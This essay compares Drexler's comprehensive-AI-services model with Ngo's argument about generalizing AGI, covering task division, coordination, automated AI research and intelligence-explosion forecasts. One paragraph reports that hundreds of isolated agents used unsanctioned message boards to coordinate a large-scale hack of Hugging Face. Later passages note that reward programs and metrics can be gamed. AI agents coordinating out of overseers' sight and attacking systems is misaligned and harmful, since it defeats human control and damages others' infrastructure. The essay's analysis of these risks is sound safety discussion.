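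Services come from research and development. Somebody finds out what the client wants, designs a system, trains it, tests it, releases it and improves it after complaints. Each of these steps is also a task, so developers can turn it into a service. Once they have automated enough of the steps, the collection can respond to an unfamiliar request by building a new service for it. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, put this in one line: "Automated service development is general intelligence." The general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, and no single agent needs to have it. (He argues that automated AI research doesn't need a general agent either.)

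The idea that many specialized systems could together outperform humans depends on separating learning from competence. Drexler notes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing something well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still seem intelligent. Similarly, a released AI service can stay fixed while development services do the learning. Ngo's AGI has to adapt to a new job itself, whereas in Drexler's model the client gets a different system for that job.

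Fixed services can still benefit from experience if developers collect it centrally, as Tesla does with data from its cars. If copies of one service managed 1,000 cafés, they would gather nearly three years of café experience every day, and an update could give every copy the lessons from it. This would help with the lack of lasting learning seen in the Stockholm café agent, at least for lessons that apply to more than one café.

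The collection also needs a way to find the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, placed so that each task is close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

Here t is the task and s is the service. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a simplified example with one number each for language, law and images, the task of checking a French contract might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its similarity is 0.8 to a translation service at (1, 0, 0), 0.96 to a contract-review service at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and 0 to a photo-sorting service at (0, 0, 1), so the task goes to the contract-review service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this kind of search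 to recommend products from a catalog of billions.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, it goes to a service that can train a new service for it. The first task in a gap therefore takes longer and costs more, but the new service then covers that gap.

### Dividing up a product launch

Drexler's own example is engineering design, in which some services work out what people want and others propose designs and test them in simulation. A company could launch a new bicycle lamp along the same lines:

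1. An interview service asks the managers what they want and writes a brief with a target price, a launch date and a budget.
2. A forecasting service uses past sales to estimate how many lamps the company could sell at different prices.
3. A design service proposes several hundred lamps, and a simulation service rejects those that would leak, overheat or cost too much.
4. A planning service combines the remaining designs with prices and markets to make a few launch plans. Separate critic services look for legal, safety and financial problems in each plan.
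5. The managers choose a plan.
6. Purchasing, translation, advertising and customer support services carry out their parts of it.
7. A monitoring service compares sales and complaints with the forecast, and developers use its records to improve the other services.

Suppose the plan includes selling lamps through cycling clubs, but no service can forecast demand there. A development service would gather data from clubs, train a new forecaster and test it before the planning service used it. Together, these services could do most of a launch team's work, though none of them could run the company.

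### Which tasks can be divided?

Well over a year before *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2019) accepted much of Drexler's model of AI services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He expected services to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a network might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that services could do everything, or that they could compete with a unified system once one existed.

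His first reason was that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing. He couldn't see how several services would share the task of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote about it.

The lamp launch has a similar problem. Suppose there are ten possible prices, ten designs and ten advertising campaigns. If the best choice of each doesn't depend on the others, three services can each compare ten options, for a total of 30. If the choices do depend on one another, for example because a cheap lamp needs a different campaign from an expensive one, no service can make its choice alone, and there are 1,000 combinations to consider.

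Drexler answers that human organizations already divide very complex work. People can learn organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately because these subjects depend little on one another, and the manager of a chemical plant needs only some of what each specialist knows. In later correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that this separation comes from the tasks themselves. Shah suspected it comes from the limits of human minds but wasn't sure how to argue the point further.

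Human organizations can't settle that question, because they all consist of people with human limits. But they show that a group can outperform any individual even when the work doesn't divide perfectly. For example, nobody could design and build an airliner alone. Ngo's objection is therefore a stronger reason to expect unified AI to beat services than to think services couldn't beat humans.

Drexler could also treat writing an essay as one service, since a bounded task may draw on broad knowledge. However, that service would have to read, discuss, reason and write about almost any subject. This illustrates Ngo's worry that "service" was becoming as vague a word as "AGI". If the services are broad enough, a collection of them differs from a collection of general systems mostly in name.

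### Designed structure and learned structure

Ngo expected advanced AI to have separate parts, but he argued that parts designed by people, or even just understood by them, would perform worse than parts found by training, because nobody knows what the best cognitive structures are. Training a whole system at once for the final result, known as end-to-end training, was already outperforming other methods. Drexler's model requires each service to have a known task. Ngo wrote that without this requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

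Drexler replies that it's hard to say what end-to-end training would mean for a system that holds conversations, drives cars and does AI research, since these tasks have different inputs, outputs and goals. He also expects components that learn in several settings to be more robust. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely meet a child chasing a ball, but a component that predicts how people move could learn about such behavior from playgrounds.

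Drexler cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialize in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them roles. This supports Drexler's claim that specialization is useful, but it also supports Ngo's view, because the specialties emerged from training and the experts all belonged to one network.

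Shah was closer to Ngo on this question. He thought that with enough computing power, data and model capacity, an integrated system would beat a modular collection at any particular task, although the collection would cope better with situations unlike its training. He therefore expected services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually. Two years later he said that the most complex tasks at any time need a structured system, and that integrated systems later take over these tasks while people find harder ones for structured systems.

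The contest results fit Shah's description well. DeepMind used AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 for different parts of the 2024 mathematical olympiad, then used a single general model in 2025. OpenAI's o3 did not need the selection procedure built for o1-ioi, but newer procedures helped other models reach higher scores.

### Abilities that many services need

Ngo also pointed out that humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. In the lamp example, nearly every service has to understand English, and several have to predict what customers will think. Suppose a company needs 1,000 services, and each takes 100 units of computation to learn these common abilities and one unit to learn its own task. Training them separately takes 101,000 units. Training the common abilities once and sharing them takes 1,100 units, about 92 times less.

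Drexler's model allows for this because services can call on other services, and Drexler counts reusing a component in a new setting as a form of transfer. In the discussion of Shah's summary, a reader proposed a single language service that would support text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and machine translation. Each would send information about its errors back to the language service, which would improve for all of them. Shah thought this service would become harder for people to interpret and more tightly integrated with the others. The proposal resembles how developers now use foundation models, except that most of a foundation model's abilities come from pretraining.

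Ngo argued that if the shared system could also learn new tasks as quickly as a person, it would need no retraining and should be called an AGI. Drexler's model includes systems that learn how to learn, as unusually large tiles. But if one tile covers most of the space, a single system again has most of the generality.

### Who coordinates the services?

A service that combines other services to do any new task seems to need a broad understanding of the world. Ngo thought it would also need superhuman planning ability and would have to follow its plans for as long as they took. This worried him because it might use the services it controlled to pursue large goals of its own.

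Shah replied that broad understanding is compatible with a bounded task, as Drexler's translation example shows. The coordinator could also consist of several services. One could spend an hour writing a plan, and another could carry out the next step of a plan in progress. Both tasks are bounded, but together the services could work on a project that lasts years. Ngo and Shah agreed that much depends on how well this sort of work can be divided.

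Shah's example shows that a planner can stop after an hour, but the planner may still have to generalize. Every product launch is different, and the planner can't have practiced on the one it is planning. If it does well with little or no extra training, it is generalizing in Ngo's sense. A hundred narrow services directed by such a planner would combine the task-based and generalization-based approaches.

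The business trials also suggest that coordination is the harder part, since the models did separate tasks better than they chose between them.

People could coordinate the services instead. Drexler expects them to keep control of strategy, because AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Ngo answered that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. Shah thought people could stay involved without slowing things down much, just as he followed Google Maps while checking that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo thought this arrangement would make the AI the chief executive and the people its board of directors. People can make up for the services' lack of generality only while human judgment still improves the result.

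Ngo and Shah also relied on different precedents. Ngo started from humans, who are single agents and the only known example of general intelligence. Shah gave more weight to how earlier technologies had developed. Ngo replied that no earlier technology had been a distributed system that could do every human task, so the history of technology offered no close precedent either.

### Could narrow systems train one another?

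Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), which published the discussion of his draft, includes a challenge from Adam Gleave. Gleave suggested that narrow systems might quickly build a simulation of a new task and train another system in it. The group could then master new tasks without any single system generalizing.

For instance, the lamp company might decide to enter the Japanese market. One system would build a simulated market, a second would train a sales system in it, and a third would test the result. The sales system might be ready by the end of the week, and it would have practiced only selling lamps in Japan.

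Ngo's reply distinguished between knowledge a new system inherits from earlier ones and knowledge it gains from fresh training. If the sales system starts with what earlier systems learned about customers, transfer has taken place, because experience of other tasks is helping with the new one. If it starts from random weights, the group is still using the task-based approach, only very quickly.

Gleave pointed out that human time and computing time can differ greatly. For example, AlphaZero got more practice in its first four hours of training than a human could in a lifetime. If a company could train an AlphaZero for any game within hours, its customers would see a fast learner. Elapsed time is the right measure for predicting how soon AI could take over a job. The amount of practice matters more if the practice has to come from the real world, because extra computing power can't make customers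 buy products any faster.

The proposal would therefore work best for tasks that are easy to simulate. For running a company, it faces the same problem as direct training, the lack of an accurate simulator. The system that builds simulators is also unlikely to be narrow in Ngo's sense. A market in Japan, a hospital and a building site would each require a different simulation, so the builder would face a new task each time. Gleave's proposal might move the need for generalization from the system that does the job to the system that prepares the training. It would avoid generalization only if the new tasks were close variations of ones the builder had already practiced.

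### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report and judged that his abstract model still fit quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, one general technology could provide many services, and developers could adapt it to a task with fine-tuning or just a prompt. He concluded that general abilities make specialization easier.

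In 2019, Drexler argued that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services because every ability would have to fit inside it. Language models showed how broad abilities could fit inside one system, and Drexler said that this undercut his argument significantly, but not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them.

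He did not accept that such agents would be more useful. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was better than a group of AI systems with separate roles, such as proposing plans and criticizing them. A reader objected that an agent that could earn money by any means, with hardly any supervision, would be enormously valuable to its owner even if services could do all the same productive work.

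Judged by Ngo's distinction between task-based and generalization-based routes, the change was larger than Drexler's overall verdict suggests. In Drexler's 2019 model, a collection of AI services became broader as developers added services. By 2023, most of the breadth came from pretraining, before developers chose a task for the system. Drexler was right that developers would keep adapting AI to separate tasks, but the systems they adapted were already general.

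Ngo didn't foresee this in 2019 either. In the discussion with Shah, he imagined a world where narrow AI had spread through every industry but couldn't do fundamental research, while separate work on general agents slowly caught up. General models now provide many of the services and also do research.

### Do teams of agents fit the model?

Teams of AI agents now divide up work much as Drexler described. In the team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, each agent had a limited assignment, and together they produced a proof that no human had found.

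However, the agents were all copies of one general model, so any of them could have taken over another's assignment with the right instructions and files. In Drexler's original picture, by contrast, a translation service couldn't do the work of a design service. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a stricter arrangement in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Today's teams don't meet that condition if the model they share is already close to AGI, as some people think the best models are.

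A team of copies still has advantages over one copy. It can try many ideas at once, and each member can work on a small part of the problem without filling its context window with the rest. These benefits come from dividing up the work and don't require the members to have different skills.

Sharing a model also makes it harder for members to check one another. Suppose five critic services each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). If they all miss the same cases, the rate stays at 20 percent and four of the critics add nothing. Drexler relied on independent critics and saw the diversity of services as an advantage over nearly identical agents. Developers can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, evidence or fine-tuning, but their errors will probably still be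 more alike than those of separately trained systems.

Agents can also organize themselves in ways their developers didn't plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Drexler had hoped that people could understand and control a collection of services through the connections between them, but these agents created their own connections. He also warned that combined services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and called for more research on preventing this.

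The success of these teams is therefore good evidence for Drexler's view that groups of AI systems can do more than one system alone, but only weak evidence for the task-based approach, because the members' skills come largely from a shared model. A better test would give three teams the same project and the same total computing power, including the power used for training. The first team would be copies of a pretrained model, the second would be versions of that model fine-tuned for different roles, and the third would be specialists trained from scratch. If the third team did as well as the others on an unfamiliar project, that would be strong evidence that AI can have broad abilities without broad pretraining.

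Few companies would pay for such a test when they can adapt a pretrained model to almost any role. The most successful specialized systems trained from scratch, such as GraphCast and AlphaFold 2, do work that depends little on language, and a general model can use them as tools.

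## Does the prediction of far-superhuman AI depend on generalization?

Ngo's case begins with the prediction that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. He argues for this mostly by appealing to AI that generalizes. If AI generalizes less well than expected, whether the prediction fails depends on which claim about generalization is wrong.

One claim is that generalization is sufficient: if developers can build AI that learns new jobs as well as people do, they can go on to build AI that far exceeds humans. Another is that generalization is necessary, so no other approach would work. A third is that generalization will produce far-superhuman AI before direct training does.

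### Sufficiency, necessity and priority

The prediction follows if good generalization is sufficient for far-superhuman AI and developers eventually get AI to generalize well. Generalization doesn't also have to be necessary, and Ngo doesn't claim that it is, since he allows that direct training might also work in the end. He does claim that the generalization-based approach will succeed first, but if he is wrong, developers would still reach far-superhuman AI, with the task-based approach getting there first.

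Far-superhuman AI is less likely if only the generalization-based approach can produce it. Suppose someone gives that approach a 70 percent chance of eventually working, and thinks that if it fails, direct training still has a 30 percent chance. The total chance is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79 percent. If direct training could not work, the total would be only 70 percent. So a critic who shows that specialized systems could do everything has refuted Ngo's view of how AI will develop, but has also given people another reason to expect far-superhuman AI.

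An AI that learns jobs as well as a person is only as good as a person, so predicting far-superhuman AI from generalization requires a further argument. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives reasons to expect AI to surpass people. Transistors pass signals millions of times faster than neurons, networks can grow much larger than brains, and evolution has had little time to select people for skills such as mathematics. Developers can also copy a trained AI cheaply. Copies of a general system could divide a hard problem among themselves and learn from one another's discoveries, whereas copying a narrow system doesn't widen the range of things it can do. Finally, AIs could help design their successors.

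Copying and speed alone might not be enough to meet Ngo's definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with all of humanity working together. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a human-level AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and working all 168 hours of the week. They would put in as many hours as 2.1 billion people with 40-hour jobs, but the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. The copies would have to make up the difference by thinking or cooperating better than people. This seems quite achievable, since every copy could have the skills of the best one, whereas most people have never trained as scientists or engineers.

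### One system or all of them together?

"AI will far exceed humans" can mean that a single system does better than humanity, or that AI systems together do. In the table below, the generalization-based approach works if AI can learn almost any new job with weeks or months of practice. The task-based approach works if developers can train AI to a superhuman level at every important task, including those with little data.

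| Which approach works | One system exceeds humanity | AI systems together exceed humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Only generalization | Yes, if it can improve well beyond human level | Yes, and probably sooner |
| Only direct training | Only at tasks it has practiced | Yes, if the work can be divided and new training is fast |
| Neither | No | No, though AI may be superhuman at many tasks |

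If both approaches work, developers can use a general system for unfamiliar tasks and train it further on particular tasks where that helps. Most leading systems now combine the two approaches in this way. If both succeed, the prediction would come true under either reading.

If the generalization-based route is the only one that works, a single system could surpass humanity, provided Ngo's reasons for expecting improvement beyond human level hold. A group would probably do so sooner, because many copies of a slightly superhuman system can do more than one copy. Ngo expected superintelligence to be a large group of AGIs by default.

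The prediction is hardest to defend if only direct training works. Developers could train one enormous network on every existing job, and it might beat humanity at all of them. But it would have trouble with a new disease or a new kind of business until somebody retrained it, while people would start adapting within weeks. A collection of systems could keep up if, as in Drexler's model, it could quickly build new services and divide the work among them.

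If neither approach works, people keep some important jobs. AI could still prove theorems and predict protein structures better than anyone. People with such tools would achieve far more than humanity could without them, but part of the achievement would be their own, so it wouldn't make the prediction true on either reading.

The choice of reading matters because Ngo goes on to argue that the AIs will be agents pursuing large-scale goals of their own. That is easier to imagine of one system, or many copies of one system, than of a thousand unrelated services. A collection of services could therefore make the first step of the argument true without supporting the later ones.

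### Why "human level" is a poor threshold

The table treats success as a yes-or-no matter. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has objected that AI's skills are very uneven, so "human level" is not a single point that a system reaches on a particular date. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces him as someone who supports AI safety work but thinks people have examined its classic arguments too little.

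Suppose a system is twenty times as good as a person at proving theorems, five times as good at programming and a third as good at selling. Its average is more than eight times the human level, but it still can't run a shop. By the time it can sell well enough to run one, its mathematics may be a thousand times better than anyone's. The system would never pass through a stage of being roughly as capable as a human.

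Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly predicted that there would be no discrete "AGI moment", because the best systems have uneven capabilities. Later evidence fits this prediction well. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, but its successor made no sales in five businesses.

Uneven skills can also limit how much AI speeds up a whole job. If programming takes up 40 percent of a research project and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project still takes 60.4 percent as long as before, a speedup of only 1.7 times. John Schulman made much the same point to Patel in September 2026, saying that models can write far more code than a person, but that this doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive.

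Garfinkel's point is a good objection to forecasts in which AI reaches human level and then suddenly leaps ahead. It doesn't count much against the prediction that AI will eventually far exceed humans, since a system with uneven skills can keep improving at all of them. It also raises the possibility that AI will become superhuman at one especially important job while still poor at many ordinary ones.

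### Could developers train AI to do AI research?

That job is AI research. If it is a task that developers can train directly, there is a way around Ngo's claim:

1. Developers train a system intensively on AI research, using experiments that a program can score.
2. The system becomes better than people at improving the way AI learns.
3. Its discoveries lead to a new system that generalizes well.
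4. The new system learns the jobs for which there is too little data to train an AI directly.

Generalization would then be a result of the task-based approach rather than an alternative to it. Ngo would be right that far-superhuman AI generalizes, but wrong about which kind of training produced the crucial advance.

Drexler called automating research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves faster and faster because it speeds up its own development. On his account, tools help people build better tools, and no agent has to rewrite itself. He also thought people could guide and monitor the work without slowing it down, because they could do so from outside the main research cycle.

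Ngo's picture is close to Drexler's. He preferred to speak of AIs advancing AI research, since almost all the work of making a network intelligent happens in training, and even a superintelligent system would struggle to improve itself by editing its own weights. He added that the computing power needed for retraining could slow progress even if AIs designed better algorithms very quickly. The main difference is that Ngo had AGIs in mind as the researchers, whereas Drexler thought specialized tools could do the work.

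Parts of AI research suit direct training very well. A pretrained model's loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A system could propose a new way to filter web pages, train a small model on the filtered pages and receive a reward if L falls, so no person has to judge the idea.

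Making training code run faster is another task with a clear score. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Anthropic tests each new model on this task. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

However, experiments are much more expensive to check than proofs. Suppose a system practices on 10,000 research problems, makes eight attempts at each, and trains a small model for $100 in every attempt. The practice would cost $8 million, which a large company can afford. At $1 million per attempt, it would cost $80 billion. Developers therefore have to use small experiments, but some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones.

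### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

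METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

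METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old rate and other factors added 0.2 times the old rate.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, without a lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change relies on Anthropic's unreleased models.

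Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements that get more out of the same compute. Growth rates of things multiplied together add up:

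overall growth = growth in multipliers + growth in compute

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra growth has to come from the multipliers. For example, if multipliers used to account for half of overall growth, they must grow three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they accounted for two thirds, they must grow 2.5 times as fast.

Discovering a multiplier takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with a fixed supply of experiments, progress grows with the square root of labor. Tripling the speed of research then requires labor to become nine times as productive. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

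Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. Suppose multipliers used to supply half the growth and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Before any allowance for harder discoveries, an overall speedup of 1.3 implies that labor became about twice as productive. A speedup of 2 implies about seven times and a speedup of 3 about eighteen times. METR wouldn't be surprised by any of these. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially as people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. (In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic itself warned that an eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.)

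The assessment only partly supports step 2 of the route around Ngo's claim. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The assessment is also weak evidence for the task-based approach, because the AI that helps Anthropic's researchers is Claude, a broadly pretrained model that has practiced programming heavily. Nobody has shown that a system trained only on AI research could do as well.

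Step 3 has even less support. The index consists of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far the results apply to broader work. If Claude helped Anthropic build training environments twice as fast, its successors could improve twice as fast on tasks like the ones in those environments without generalizing any better. A useful follow-up would measure how fast models improve on tasks that are new to them and their developers, for example by comparing first-day scores on new versions of ARC.

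### The argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that spending on training environments showed how poorly models generalize. He now expects AI research to be one of the first jobs they master. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The two positions are compatible because models can be bad at learning new jobs while developers teach them AI research, the one job that leads to models that learn better.

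Patel's main evidence is that AI went from barely solving high school math competition problems to proving famous conjectures in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can matter more to them than many proofs. AI companies, however, mostly want whatever improves training, even if no one can explain it.

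One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers already knew that attention, a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input, helped with long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. In mathematics, AI is now very good at this kind of work, persistently combining known ideas.

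Patel also cites signs that the change has begun. Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of usage a day during the summer. The OpenAI figure measures usage, which may have grown much faster than the value of what the researchers produced.

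Patel does not think current models are general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to make about as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, after which AI would be general in the way people are.

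### Who chooses what to measure?

In a response to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu objected that before an AI can improve a metric, somebody has to define one that it can't game. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into good metrics is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel answered that good metrics already exist, such as loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images.

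The history of the transformer is good evidence that an advance on a narrow task can have very general effects, as step 3 requires. The proposed metrics are less convincing. Learning new games was supposed to test general ability, but doing it well hasn't made models good at running businesses. Wu objects that once developers aim at a measure of generality, a high score may no longer mean that the model is general, and the results of 2026 support this objection.

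Patel also points to a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs. The data improved mostly because people found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this without being experts in medicine or law, so an AI trained only as a machine learning researcher could do it too. This supports his case for pretraining, but it is less clear that it applies to reinforcement learning, where somebody who knows the job often has to say what good work looks like.

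Choices about what to work on are also hard to score. A research director who picks the wrong direction may not find out for a year, and even then can't see what the other choices would have led to. If 50 laboratories had each made one such choice a month for ten years, there would be 6,000 examples, far fewer than the 24 million business decisions estimated earlier for chief executives. Ngo's data argument therefore applies inside AI research too. An AI could avoid this problem by trying every direction, but only if it had enough computing power for all the experiments.

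### Would automated research run out of steam?

Even a superhuman AI researcher might not bring about an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

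They mainly disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real data. Each improvement makes the AIs better at finding the next one, so ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to give this scenario a high probability.

In a simplified model, AIs take 12 months to double the efficiency of their software, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do in a given time. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The total stays under 48 months however many doublings there are, so progress becomes explosive within four years unless it meets some other limit. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 15 and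 nearly 19 months, and progress slows down. The dispute is over whether the factor by which the required research grows with each doubling is above or below 2, and a shortage of experiments could raise it.

METR's results don't show whether it is above or below 2, since a one-time doubling of speed is compatible with either. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and a year is too short to rule out a slowdown after several more doublings.

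Erdil still expects substantial progress. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects that weaknesses such as the amount of data AI needs will then disappear fairly quickly, so he assumes that step 3 will work. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic also warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

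### What the route changes

Even if far-superhuman AI is coming either way, the route affects which abilities arrive first. Under the task-based approach, AI should master jobs roughly in order of how much data exists for them and how easily a program can score them, so it would learn programming well before running a café. If AI generalizes well, its abilities should arrive closer together. The route through AI research would be the most uneven. AI could be superhuman at designing AI while most people still found it unreliable at their own jobs, which would give them little warning of what was coming next.

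The route also affects timing. Suppose AI still has to learn 1,000 kinds of job, and developers can build good training for 50 of them a year. Direct training would then take 20 years. A system that needed three months of practice for each job could learn them all in three months, if enough copies practiced at once. Automated research could shorten the 20 years by building the training faster, but it couldn't shorten the wait for results from jobs that have to be practiced in the real world.

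Perhaps the most important difference is how much of an AI's behavior developers can supervise during training. Developers who train an AI directly for a job score its behavior in that job thousands of times before anyone relies on it, whereas an AI that generalizes to a job may do important things that nobody has ever scored. If developers lack the data to train an AI directly as a chief executive, they also lack the data to train away its bad habits in that role.

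Ngo thinks of rewards as tools for shaping an AI's motivations, because a reward function can't cover every situation the AI will later face. On this view, how those motivations carry over to new tasks matters most. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, has put more weight on continuing to train AI on the work it is actually doing. The training data then reflect the AI's current situation, and people can correct a bad pattern after a few mistakes, as long as no single mistake does lasting damage.

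Christiano's approach is promising for frequent, small decisions. If an AI answers 10,000 customers a day and people check 1 percent of the answers, a fault that affects one answer in a hundred should turn up about once a day. The approach is much harder to apply to the jobs in Ngo's argument. If a chief executive makes one major decision a month and the results take five years to appear, the executive will have made 60 more decisions before anyone can score the first by its outcome. People could instead score the reasoning behind each decision, perhaps with help from other AIs, but they would need to recognize good reasoning in a system that was better at the job than they were.

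Direct training doesn't guarantee good behavior either. KataGo trained only on Go and still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit. A program that scores only results can also reward an AI for reaching them in ways its developers would reject. The route through AI research could combine both problems. Developers would score the automated researcher on its experiments, counting a lower loss as success, and the system it invented would then do jobs that nobody had scored.
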